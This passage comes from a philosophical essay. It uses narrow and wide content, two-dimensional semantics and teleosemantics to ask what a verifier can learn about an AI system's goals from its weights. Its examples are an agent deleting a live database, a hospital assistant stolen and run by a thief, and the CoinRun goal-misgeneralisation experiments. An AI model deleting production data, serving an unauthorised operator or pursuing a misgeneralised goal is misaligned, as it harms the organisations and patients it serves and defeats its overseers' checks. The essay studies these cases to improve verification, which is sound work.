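*Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) is harsher, arguing that Fodor relied on inconsistent readings of his condition and that no consistent reading gives him the result he wanted. Baker found another inconsistency. Fodor had said that causal powers depend only on a thing's internal physical structure, but he had also said that being a planet is a causal power and that one of two molecularly identical rocks could be a planet while the other was not.

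Baker recommended giving up the first claim, which is also the first premise of the internalist's argument about AI. The internalist would do better to give up the second claim. She can say that a planet's path results from the rock's own powers and its position, just as weight results from mass and gravity. She then has to defend only the claim that duplicates in the same circumstances do the same things, and neither Burge nor Baker gives a convincing counterexample to that.

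According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor later abandoned the idea that narrow content was important for psychology, and Lalor dates the change to 1994. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, say that he underplayed the attractions of narrow content, since the contents of our thoughts seem to stay the same whatever causal environment we are in. A verifier needs to know how much she can learn about a system's goals from its internal state, whether or not narrow content figures in the laws of psychology.

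### What a model's outputs depend on

For a language model, the answer depends on what counts as the internal state. The weights alone are not enough, because they do not determine what the model outputs. The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program, the sampler, picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

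For the database agent, the sequence includes the company's instructions, notes that a memory system has saved from earlier sessions, and results from the database and other tools. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. If a long session has pushed the sentence "never delete the orders table" out of the window, the model may send a command that it would otherwise have avoided. The tools also determine which commands are available.

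The sampler makes a difference too. Suppose the model gives a probability of 20% to a token that begins a delete command and 80% to one that begins a harmless query. A sampler that always takes the most probable token will never start the delete command, while one that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will start it in a fifth of runs.

Even with the first kind of sampler, two runs on the same input can produce different outputs, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the most common format for such calculations, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. This tiny difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one copy writes a different token, everything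 it writes afterwards may be different.

It therefore helps to distinguish a model's standing dispositions from its active states. The weights embody the dispositions, stay the same whether or not the model is running, and determine how it would respond to any input. The activations are the active states, which exist only while the model processes a particular input. This is like the difference between knowing French and being halfway through a French sentence. Two copies of one model always have the same dispositions, but they have the same active states only if they have received the same input.

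Each kind of state supports a different prediction. If the verifier knows the weights and the sampling settings, she knows the policy, apart from rounding effects. If she also knows what a particular copy has just read, she can calculate its activations and how likely it is to delete the table now. To predict with certainty whether it will, she would also need the random numbers the sampler is about to use.

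She must also decide where the system ends. The agent may keep notes from earlier sessions in a file that it rereads every morning. If she counts the file as part of the system, two copies with the same weights but different notes are not duplicates. If she doesn't, the file is part of the context. Either choice is workable, but if she approves the agent based on its weights alone, she won't know what it will do after it has rewritten its notes.

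The text a model reads may also be false. Suppose both copies have the sentence "You are connected to a test database" in their instructions, because somebody forgot to remove it from the live version. The sentence affects both copies' activations in the same way, but it is true only of the copy connected to the test database.

### The probability of harm

The internalist's separation of a system from its circumstances can be written as a formula for the probability that a run does harm:

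P(harm) = Σₑ P(e) × Σᵧ policy(y | xₑ) × harm(e, y)

Here *e* is an environment where the model might run, P(e) is the share of runs that take place there, and xₑ is the input that the environment supplies. The policy gives the probability of each output *y* for that input. The last term is 1 if the output does harm in that environment and 0 if it doesn't. For each environment, the formula adds up the probabilities of the harmful outputs and multiplies the total by the share of runs. The sum of these results over all environments is the probability of harm. For an agent that works in many steps, *y* is a series of commands, and the probability of each command depends on how the environment responded to the earlier ones.

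Suppose the model deletes data in 20% of runs, both in the sandbox and on the live system. The deletions are always harmless in the sandbox and always harmful on the live system. If 5% of runs are live, the probability that a run causes harm is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the company raises the live share to 50%, the probability is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, which is ten times as high even though the model's weights are the same.

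The company could also leave half the runs on the live system and give the agent read-only access. The agent would still send the delete command in 20% of runs, but the database would reject it, and the probability of harm from deletions would be zero. A verifier who examined only the network would find the same tendency to delete data in all of these cases.

She could work out from the policy alone that the probability of harm was between 0 and 20%, assuming that deletion was the only danger. To rule out harm without looking at the surroundings, she would have to show that none of the model's possible outputs could do harm anywhere it might run. Hardly any useful system would meet that standard, because even the answer "yes" can kill someone if the question was whether the power to a cable was off.

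The policy term also shows how sandbox tests can go wrong. The sandbox input may differ from the live input, for instance because the customers in the dummy database have obviously invented names. A model might delete nothing when it processes such names and still delete data in 20% of live runs. If 5% of runs are live, one run in a hundred would be harmful, as before, but the sandbox tests would have found nothing. Internalists have a good case here, because a verifier who can inspect the weights and run the model on any input has a chance of discovering the problem before any customer does.

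According to Lalor, Colin McGinn treats the environment's contribution to content as a variable that the laws of psychology can generalise over without mentioning any particular environment. The formula treats *e* in this way, and the policy can be described for every value of *e* at once. But calculating the risk also requires knowing how often the model runs in each environment and what its outputs do there, and the weights don't contain those facts.

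Externalists might notice that the formula has no term for what the model's goal is about. The verifier could fill in every value without deciding whether the model was aiming at the customers' orders or only at the largest table in this database. In this case, the information she needs from outside the model is about its surroundings. A statement of the goal's wide content could give her part of that information, but a list of the agent's permissions might serve her better.

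### Outputs and deeds

The live copy's output was a command, and its deed, which includes the output's effects, was to destroy the records. The sandbox copy produced the same output, but its deed was only to delete a dummy table.

Fodor considered the objection that Oscar and his twin behave differently, since one asks for water and the other for XYZ. He replied that their brain states would then have to differ too, which he thought absurd. Egan answered with an example of two physically identical telephone answering machines. The manufacturer built the first for single people, to greet callers with "I love you. Please leave a message," and sold the second to the Isle of View Hotel, where the same sounds mean "Isle of View. Please leave a message." Linguists would classify the messages differently, but this doesn't imply any physical difference between the machines. Fodor's reply works only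 if physically identical systems must behave the same way, which is what his opponents deny.

Egan did not think this helped the externalists. They had argued that the twins must have different mental states because they behave differently. That inference has the same gap, since the difference in behaviour may come entirely from the surroundings. A verifier would make the same mistake if she concluded that one copy has a worse goal than the other because it destroyed a company's records and the other has done nothing wrong.

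A harmful deed, like Oedipus's marriage, need not match anything the agent was aiming at. Gaukroger describes a woman, Dora, who drinks a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. It would be odd to deny that she drank the water intentionally, and just as odd to say that she intentionally drank poisoned water. The live copy with the outdated sentence in its instructions is in a similar position. If it was aiming at anything, it was aiming to delete a table to free up disk space. The same description would fit the sandbox copy's goal, and the difference between their deeds comes from the table.

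At its strongest, Fodor's argument therefore applies only to outputs. Duplicates that receive the same input are equally likely to send the delete command, whatever system receives it. It doesn't follow that they are equally likely to destroy a company's records, and refining the notion of a causal power doesn't change this, because the records are not part of the model.

Gaukroger allows that there may be no single correct way to sort behaviour, and that people can sort it differently for different purposes. An engineer who wants to know why the model keeps deleting tables can treat the two commands as the same behaviour, and will probably learn more that way, but the company's insurer has to distinguish them because only one led to a claim.

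## An assistant that serves its operator and the two-dimensional account of content

Some goals depend explicitly on who is using the system. Suppose a company trains an assistant for a hospital, and the assistant's goal is that its operator gets what it asks for. The hospital's managers want to send the Northside clinic the list of patients waiting for surgery, so they type "Send the list to the clinic." Suppose instead that a thief has copied the weights and the list, and is running the assistant on his own machine. He wants to sell the list to a buyer he calls "the clinic" to avoid attention, so he types the same sentence.

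The hospital's copy and the thief's copy have the same weights and the same input, so they are internal duplicates. They have the same goal in one sense, since each aims to give its operator what the operator asks for, but different goals in another, since only the hospital's copy aims to get the list to Northside. On a two-dimensional account of content, both descriptions are correct. Each thought or goal has a narrow content and a wide content, and the narrow content together with the system's surroundings determines the wide content.

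### A table of contexts and worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the idea in a table about Oscar, who looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks that it contains water. As in Putnam's story, his word "water" refers to the liquid he grew up with, so whether his thought is true depends on both that liquid and what is in the beaker. We can make a similar table for the assistant, using three contexts. A context is a system's surroundings and history, including where and when the system is within them.

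- In context 1, the hospital runs the assistant, and the list goes to Northside.
- In context 2, the thief runs it, and the list goes to the buyer.
- In context 3, the thief runs it, but he has forgotten to change the address book that he copied along with the weights, so the list goes to Northside.

Each row of the table takes its operator from one of three contexts. The columns are the worlds of those contexts, and T means that the row's operator gets what it wanted in that column's world.

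| | World 1: the list goes to Northside | World 2: the list goes to the buyer | World 3: the list goes to Northside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1: the hospital is the operator | **T** | F | T |
| Context 2: the thief is the operator | F | **T** | F |
| Context 3: the thief is the operator | F | T | **F** |

When the hospital is the operator, the goal is for the list to go to Northside, which happens in worlds 1 and 3. When the thief is the operator, the goal is for the list to go to the buyer, which happens only in world 2. Contexts 2 and 3 have the same operator, so their rows are the same.

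Each row gives the goal's wide content in one context. If a verifier knows that the first row applies, she knows which outcome the assistant is working towards and can decide whether she approves of it. But to learn which row applies, she has to find out who is running the assistant, and the weights do not contain that fact.

The diagonal, in bold, pairs each context with its own world. Its values, T, T, F, represent whether the assistant's operator got what it asked for, whoever the operator was. All internal duplicates share this diagonal, so it is a candidate for the goal's narrow content. Context 1, in which a clinic receives the names of its future patients, and context 2, in which a criminal sells them, both satisfy this goal. Any harm the agents in the earlier case did by deleting a table was a side effect, but in context 2 the assistant does harm by achieving exactly what it aims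 at. Even a correct statement of its narrow goal therefore does not rule the harm out.

The diagonal does show a risk that the first row leaves out. If the developer told the hospital only that the assistant aims to get the list to Northside, the managers might conclude that a stolen copy would be useless to a thief. The second T on the diagonal shows that a thief could use it. Context 3 could mislead a verifier in the opposite way. Because the list reaches the right people, someone who judged the assistant by results might think it was still loyal to the hospital, when it had failed the operator it was trying to serve.

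### Functions from contexts to wide contents

The whole table also illustrates an older view, which Ned Block called the mapping theory. In the 1980s, Stephen White and Jerry Fodor each proposed that narrow content is a function that assigns one wide content to each context. On this view, the assistant's narrow goal is the function that assigns *the list goes to Northside* to context 1 and *the list goes to the buyer* to context 2.

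According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor himself saw two difficulties. English sentences have wide content, so none of them seems able to express a narrow content. And a rule of this kind is true or false only in a context, so it may not deserve to be called content. A further difficulty is that almost any function from contexts to contents seems to qualify, and the theory gives no way to find the one that belongs to a particular state.

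The diagonal avoids the difficulty about truth, since it has a truth value in every context where the state exists. Robert Stalnaker introduced diagonal propositions for a different purpose, and it is not clear that anyone has proposed them as an account of narrow content. They also have a drawback for a verifier, who must know what the goal is about in each context before she can work out the diagonal. She therefore needs a theory of wide content before she can state the narrow content.

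### Considering a scenario as actual

In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) tries to define narrow content without relying on wide content. He starts from what a thinker could rule out by reasoning alone. Reasoning alone can't show that the liquid in the lakes is H2O, so the thought that water is XYZ is "epistemically possible", although it is false. A scenario is such a possibility with every detail filled in.

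Chalmers usually represents a scenario as a possible world marked with an individual and a time, because a complete objective description of a world may not determine where the thinker is in it. Software can easily be in this position. If the hospital's copy and the thief's copy ran at the same moment in the same world, either copy could have a complete objective description of both machines and still be unable to tell which one it was running on.

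To consider a scenario as actual is to suppose that things really are that way and ask what follows. If it turns out that the lakes contain XYZ, water is XYZ. To consider a scenario as counterfactual is to ask what would have been true if things had been that way, given how they actually are. According to Putnam and Saul Kripke, if the lakes had contained XYZ, XYZ would still not have been water. A thought's epistemic content is the pattern of its truth values across scenarios considered as actual, and its subjunctive content is the pattern across worlds considered as counterfactual.

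The same distinction applies to the assistant. If the hospital's copy considers context 2 as actual, it should conclude that its operator is the thief and has got what he asked for. If it considers context 2 as counterfactual, it should conclude that its operator, the hospital, would not have got what it asked for. The first answer is on the diagonal and the second is in the top row.

Chalmers argues that epistemic content is narrow and subjunctive content is often wide. Oscar and his twin would draw the same conclusions about any scenario, and so would a duplicate brain kept in a vat. Likewise, if Burge's arthritis patient accepts that the people around him use "arthritis" for a disease that can occur in the thigh, he should accept that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and so should any duplicate of him.

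In the operator table, epistemic content and the diagonal have the same values, but Chalmers does not define epistemic content as a diagonal. The diagonal is defined only for contexts that contain the state being evaluated. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to make sure that no AI system is running at midnight. If the assistant succeeds, its goal no longer exists at midnight, so the diagonal has no value for a context centred on that moment. On Chalmers's account, however, a scenario can make a thought true or false even if nobody in the scenario has the thought. For example, *I am a philosopher* is true of a scenario centred on Kant, whatever Kant is thinking.

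For White and Fodor, a narrow content is a function from the context in which a thought occurs to a wide content. An epistemic content takes a scenario and returns a truth value directly, so it can itself be true or false. White also required the context to contain a functional duplicate of the original thinker. Block objected that two people could then share a narrow content only if they were functional duplicates, and that all of a person's narrow contents would change whenever he learned anything. If a developer updated an assistant every week, none of its goals would survive an update. Epistemic content is more stable, because a new belief about which scenario is actual does not usually change what would follow from each scenario.

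Chalmers holds that epistemic content, rather than subjunctive content, drives behaviour. If his trousers are on fire and you are watching, you and he may have beliefs with the same subjunctive content, that his trousers are on fire at that time, but he will jump into a river and you won't. Similarly, if the hospital's manager sent a request from a private account that the assistant did not recognise, the assistant would not treat it as its operator's request, even though it was. Chalmers grants that whether an action succeeds also depends on the thinker's current environment.

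In a note, he suggests that desires may be "more deeply two-dimensional" than beliefs. His examples include "I wish I were two inches taller." No one is taller in a scenario than they are in that same scenario, so the diagonal of this wish would be false everywhere. The wish still makes sense because, given a person's actual height, it picks out the worlds in which that person is taller. The assistant's diagonal is similarly incomplete. It shows that the goal fails in context 3, but only the row shows that the buyer's getting the list would have satisfied it.

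A verifier therefore needs the whole table to state a goal. An internalist can accept this, because Chalmers treats the full two-dimensional pattern as internally determined. The system's internal state would then fix the table, and its surroundings would determine only which row applies.

### Serving the operator or serving the hospital

Training might instead have given the assistant the goal that *the hospital* gets what it asks for. White's version of the mapping view helps distinguish this goal from the operator goal. He separated the context in which a thinker acquires a concept from the context in which the concept occurs. If somebody moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O in the morning, because he acquired his concept of water on Earth.

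The operator goal depends on the context of occurrence, so it is about the thief as soon as the thief starts the machine. The hospital goal depends on the context of acquisition, so even after the weights are copied, it is still about the hospital, whose requests shaped the assistant's training. All three rows of the hospital goal's table therefore read T, F, T, and so does its diagonal.

While the hospital is running the assistant, the two goals have the same wide content. A verifier who described each goal only by what would satisfy it in the world would describe them identically and miss the difference that matters most if somebody steals the weights. Their narrow contents differ, because the diagonal is T, T, F for one and T, F, T for the other.

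This also causes trouble for a notation that Valerie Walker and Stich proposed for expressing narrow contents in English. They put a wide content in brackets, so "[the list goes to Northside]" covers every state with that wide content and all duplicates of those states elsewhere. But the operator goal and the hospital goal would then have the same label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection with a human example: Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, but they think of water in very different ways.

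Chalmers borrows from Gareth Evans the name "Julius" for whoever actually invented the zip. "Julius" and "the inventor of the zip" have the same epistemic content, but if Ned Kelly had invented the zip, he would have been the inventor of the zip without being Julius. The operator goal works like "Julius". While the hospital is in charge, the goal is about the hospital, so a world in which a thief takes over and gets his way counts as a failure. An assistant might instead have the closely related goal of bringing about a world in which whoever operates it gets what they ask for. Even while the hospital was in charge, a successful theft would satisfy that goal just as well.

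| Goal | Row for context 1 | Row for context 2 | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual operator gets what it asks for | T F T | F T F | T T F |
| Whoever operates the assistant gets what they ask for | T T F | T T F | T T F |
| The hospital gets what it asks for | T F T | T F T | T F T |

A verifier can tell these goals apart by behaviour only in situations where they lead to different actions. To separate the first goal from the third, she has to give the assistant good evidence that a new operator is running it, and then make a request that conflicts with the hospital's wishes. Ordinary use at the hospital will not separate them. A test in which someone pretends to be the hospital will not either, because the assistant will receive the same text as usual and respond in the same way.

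A harmless request would be a better choice than a request to sell patients' names, which the assistant might refuse out of concern for privacy rather than loyalty to the hospital. Suppose the hospital and the new operator both want the last free slot on a courier's schedule. An assistant with the hospital goal will book it for the hospital, while an assistant with either of the other goals will book it for the new operator. The assistant must treat the change of operator as real. If it takes the message as a story, its answer may show only what it thinks a loyal assistant would have done.

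A different test would distinguish the first goal from the second. While the hospital is still in charge, the verifier can give the assistant an opportunity to let an outsider take control. If the assistant aims to satisfy its actual operator, it has a reason to prevent this, since the outsider may stop the hospital from getting what it asked for. If the assistant aims to satisfy whoever operates it, it has no such reason, and it might do better under an operator with easier requests. The two goals have the same diagonal, so a verifier who knew only the diagonal could not predict this difference in behavior.

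None of these goals protects patients in every case. The hospital goal does not protect them from a thief who can impersonate the hospital. It could also cause trouble if another organisation lawfully took over the service and the assistant kept working for the hospital.

Daniel Dennett suggested another way to get from behaviour to narrow content, which is to find the environments to which an organism is best suited and treat them as the way the world is from its point of view. The organism does not have to answer questions, so the method works for cats and dogs and could be tried on software. But it may infer beliefs from what is only a habit. A baby pulls its hand away from hot things, which suits a world where heat damages the body, but this does not show that the baby believes heat is damaging. Similarly, an assistant that sends lists wherever its operator wants is best suited to a world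 of honest operators, but it may not represent operators as honest or dishonest at all.

### Slow switching

Suppose that Oscar moves to Twin Earth for good and never finds out. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H2O, and he is often wrong about what is in his glass. But as he spends years drinking XYZ, it becomes more plausible that his thoughts are about XYZ, though he notices no change in them. Burge introduced such cases, known as slow switching, in 1988.

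The hospital goal could drift in a similar way. Suppose the hospital closes, and a second hospital takes over its name and computers and uses the assistant for ten years. In the first week, the assistant is mistaking the second hospital for the first, but by the tenth year it seems more natural to say that it serves the second.

If the developer keeps training the assistant on the new hospital's requests, a verifier who compares the old and new files will see that the weights have changed. If the weights stay the same, a certificate stating which hospital the assistant serves might become false even though nobody has altered the assistant, and the verifier would find no difference in the file. But the assistant's goal might not switch in that case. Oscar's years on Twin Earth leave traces in his memory, whereas an assistant with frozen weights and no saved notes keeps no trace of the requests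 it has handled. Someone who thinks content depends on such traces could deny that the assistant's goal had drifted.

An internalist can reply, correctly, that a switch of this kind makes no difference to outputs, but the switch could still affect how an investigator classifies an incident. Suppose the assistant sends the second hospital a confidential file that belonged to the first. Soon after the switch, this would be a mistake about whom the assistant was dealing with, whereas later it would be what the assistant was aiming to do. The investigator would have to look at the assistant's history to tell which it was.

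The assistant's own account would not help her, even if she trusted it. Both before and after the switch, it might correctly report that it serves "the hospital". Burge accepted a similar conclusion about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we know the contents of our own thoughts by introspection, but denied that this lets us tell whether two of them are the same.

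### What to hold constant

To fill in a diagonal, a verifier has to decide which contexts contain the state she is asking about. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the obvious ways of deciding all fail. If she holds constant only the symbol in Oscar's mind that he would express as "water is wet", that symbol could mean that dogs have fur in another mental language, so the diagonal would be true in a world with furry dogs and nothing like water. If she holds the wide content constant, the diagonal will be false on Twin Earth, although the belief of Oscar's twin should be true there. If she holds the narrow content constant, she must already know what it is.

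The trouble with symbols can also arise in software. A language model receives text as numbers, and a separate program, the tokenizer, has a list that matches each number with a piece of text. If the assistant's weights were run with a different list, the number for "operator" might stand for "parrot" instead. A verifier who held only the weights constant would have to include the context in which they run with that different list.

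In practice, she can specify that she means the weights with their usual tokenizer and message format. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly proposes that narrowness could be relative to a set of possibilities. The fewer possibilities the set includes, the more contents count as narrow. This suits a verifier, because she can leave parrots out of the set but must include thieves. However, she still has to judge what the goal would be about in each remaining context, and for that she needs a theory of wide content.

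Chalmers replies that his account holds nothing constant, because the scenario need not contain a copy of the thought. He looks instead at how the original thought relates to the hypothesis that the scenario is actual, which the thinker's idealised rational judgements determine. This is a good answer to Block and Stalnaker, but it is harder to apply to an AI system than to Oscar. A verifier can ask Oscar what he would conclude if the lakes turned out to contain XYZ, but she cannot rely on the assistant's answer in the same way. She would have to work out how it would respond to each hypothesis from its internals, or from tests like the one with the courier.

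She would also have to decide which of the assistant's responses were rational judgements and which were mistakes. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has explained epistemic content in terms of anything more basic. He thinks it depends on a combination of functional organisation and conscious experience. If so, a complete description of how the assistant works might not be enough to establish whether its goals have epistemic content, though it could still reveal a pattern of dispositions that plays much of the same role.

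### Describing the goal in neutral words

Chalmers requires that descriptions of scenarios use only words that have the same reference on Earth and Twin Earth, apart from a few such as "I" and "now". Speaks explains why in *More than you ever wanted to know about epistemic two-dimensionalism* (2007). Suppose a description of Twin Earth contained the word "water". If we read the description as being about a counterfactual world, it could correctly include "water is H2O", and the scenario would then give the wrong result. If we read it as being about that world considered as actual, we would be relying on the epistemic content of "water", which the scenario was supposed to help define.

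"Operator" is a risky word for a similar reason. In a licence agreement, it might mean the organisation with a legal right to use the software, so a thief could never be the operator. To an engineer, it might mean whoever is running the software. A developer and a hospital could agree that the assistant "serves its operator" but disagree about whether it would serve a thief.

One way to find a safer description is to list everything a system aims at and remove whatever an internal duplicate might not aim at, as Curtis Brown proposed for beliefs. For the assistant, this removes *Northside gets the list* and *the hospital gets what it asks for*, because the thief's copy aims at neither. It may also remove *the operator gets what it asks for*, if lawyers decide who the operator is. What remains is something like *whoever writes in the part of the input reserved for instructions gets what they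 ask for*. This description is clumsy, but it makes the weakness obvious, because a thief can write in that part too.

Even "writes" and "asks" may depend partly on a community's conventions, and several philosophers doubt that a completely neutral language is possible. Chalmers answers that a description is only a rough guide to a narrow content, which is itself the pattern of truth values across scenarios. A verifier could therefore report a short description with a list of test cases and their results, as the operator table does. She might do the same in the kind of log Chalmers later proposed for an AI system's attitudes.

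The pattern of truth values can also be too coarse. Since Chalmers idealises the reasoning, any two thoughts that someone could in principle prove equivalent have the same epistemic content. Suppose one assistant aims to release a file to anyone who enters a prime factor of 8,051, and another to anyone who enters 83 or 97. These conditions are equivalent, but a system that was bad at arithmetic might behave differently depending on which aim it had. Chalmers accepts that this is a problem and suggests defining a finer content by idealising the reasoning less.

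Speaks objects more generally that Chalmers defines epistemic content in terms of what a thinker can know by reasoning alone. Nearly everyone can therefore agree that thoughts have such content, but it cannot explain how such knowledge is possible. Speaks thinks the interesting question is what else it explains. In the assistant's case, it would explain why a stolen copy works for the thief once the copy has evidence of who is running it, which a verifier would want to know before the theft.

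### Duplicates in different rooms

The most sustained attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They accept that one can assign contents to thoughts while ignoring the thinker's surroundings, but they doubt that any such assignment would be useful. They think a useful assignment should at least give every thought the right truth value in the circumstances where it occurs.

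In an example based on theirs, Varnsen and his exact duplicate sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250." Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is wrong, because he is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, so content and world together cannot determine whether a thought is true. Its truth must also depend on the thinker, and similar cases show that it must depend on the time too. This alone is not a problem for Chalmers's account, because his scenarios already mark an individual and a time.

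The next example is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half thinks "Kit is human", but the left half's thought is about a man and the right half's is about a wax model of him. The first thought is true and the second is false, although the world, thinker and time are the same. Adding location as another parameter does not help, because in other cases the location is the same too. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude that a defender of narrow content will end up treating truth as relative to the individual thought, which they regard as an unattractive form of relativism.

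A less fanciful example comes from computing, where a server can run several conversations through one copy of a model at the same time. Suppose two of them contain exactly the same text, but one comes from the hospital and the other from a thief with a stolen password. If the model represents *my operator is entitled to this list* in both conversations, that representation is true in the first and false in the second. We could count each conversation as a separate agent, much as Anandi Hattiangadi suggested counting the two halves of Mirror Man's brain. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that this approach cannot handle.

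Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that the argument depends on too strict a view of what is internal. On that view, narrow content can depend only on general features of a thinker's internal state, which an exact duplicate would share. Bourget and Mendelovici also let it depend on particular items inside the thinker. Mirror Man's thoughts could then be about *the person that caused this experience*, with a different experience in each half of his brain. In the server example, the model could have a thought about *whoever caused this activation*, with a different activation in each conversation.

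The reply deals with Mirror Man but creates a problem for a verifier. If content can depend on a particular activation in one copy, exact duplicates can differ in content, and what the verifier learns about one copy's goal may not hold for another. The difference may be small, because both copies still serve whoever sent the message they are reading. But a verifier who wants to approve a thousand copies after inspecting one file needs a kind of content that duplicates share.

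Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne also argued that internalism becomes trivial once particular items count as internal. One of their reasons was that each event might exist in only one possible world. If so, no two possible thinkers would have the same particular events inside them, and any content would count as internally fixed. Bourget and Mendelovici answer with the example of Tom Hanks's nose. Suppose we define an object as his nose exactly as it is in the actual world, including its distance from every particle in the universe. Hanks could have that object on his face only if the rest of the universe matched, so having it is not an internal property of his.

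Their other reason was that it is too easy to invent contents that do not depend on surroundings. For instance, one could assign "2+2=4" to every thought. Bourget and Mendelovici respond that a thought's narrow content must be something the thought actually represents, which excludes arbitrary assignments. They think internalists always meant this, although it is hard to state formally.

This is a reasonable defence of internalism, but most of the verifier's work remains. The operator goal and the hospital goal both fit everything the assistant does while the hospital is running it. The assistant represents at most one of them, and Bourget and Mendelovici offer no method for finding out which, if either.

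## The CoinRun agent: training history against internal dispositions

While the hospital ran its assistant, nothing the assistant did could show whether its goal was to serve its operator or to serve the hospital. Researchers have produced a similar ambiguity in a real AI agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin.

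Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. Touching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent started each level on the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels for training, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

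The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere it could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, which occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When an agent dies or gets stuck, by contrast, its capabilities have failed. Langosco and colleagues thought goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one is likely to reach by accident.

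### The failure rates

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a policy that could not see the coin. They plotted the failure rates but gave no percentages in the text. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level failed less often than that policy would have, so coins may have had some slight influence on it. Agents generalised far better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), and more randomisation helped further.

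Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and did give percentages. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They thought the agent's small advantage might come from avoiding hazards better. Their company was promoting its own training method. They also scored the agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so their percentages cannot be applied to the earlier graph.

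In one level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. This suggests that it was not trying to get the coin, although someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that it was trying and was not very good at it.

### What the training selected for

According to one family of theories, whether the agent wanted the coin or the end of the level depends on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a representation is about depends on its function, which is usually whatever effect led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve things of its kind. The content is therefore wide, and most defenders of these theories accept that two physical replicas could represent different things.

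Ruth Millikan applies the idea to frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan looks at the prey-catching system that uses the frog's visual signal and asks what had to be present in the past for the signal to help frogs survive. The answer is food, so the signal means that there is food, even when the frog snaps at something inedible. Karen Neander also explains functions by selection. For her, a trait's function is what earlier examples of it did that helped an animal's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genes behind it. But she argues that theories like Millikan's can give the wrong contents for perception, because they may skip the visible features that, according to mainstream theories of vision, a perceiver has to represent first.

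Most of this literature deals with states that resemble belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, and a goal is more like a desire. David Papineau's theory covers desires directly, holding that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. In CoinRun, that effect seems to be getting the coin. Training strengthened whatever drives the agent through a level because it brought the agent to coins, and reaching the wall would have earned nothing without a coin there. On this view, the agent has the goal of getting the coin even while running past it.

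These theories are designed to allow something to have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot do so, and biologists could hardly speak of malfunctions otherwise. In the same way, an agent could have the goal of getting coins without any disposition to seek them. This makes the theories a poor guide for a verifier. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its training history would have concluded that it was to get the coin and passed the agent, like a mechanic who passes a car because its brakes were designed to stop it, without checking whether they work.

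Philosophers have proposed using history in this way for AI systems. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. The network's structure doesn't explain why this number is an assessment of her creditworthiness, so the bank describes the training, in which the network learned to match scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants. This is a reasonable account of what the score means. But if the network had learned to detect something that merely tended to accompany bad credit in the old records, its output would still be labeled "credit risk" because of the same history, and nobody could tell from the label what the network was detecting.

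### The kimu and the red flag

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to make a similar objection to Millikan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because the climb kept the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents a place free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

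Pietroski described a behavioural test in which someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, and the kimu eagerly join them. Langosco and colleagues ran much the same test when they moved the coin. Selection favoured the kimu's climb because it avoided snorf, and training favoured the agent's run because it reached coins, but each resulting disposition followed something else that had always been present.

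Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu represent "fewer snorf" rather than "red". Carolyn Price defends this by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to watch the sun rise. That may make good sense of the climb, but it doesn't mean the kimu can be relied on to avoid snorf.

People show a similar gap between what selection favoured and what they pursue. One objection to Papineau is that someone may want sex without wanting babies, although selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, and another of their experiments illustrates it. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went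 out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless.

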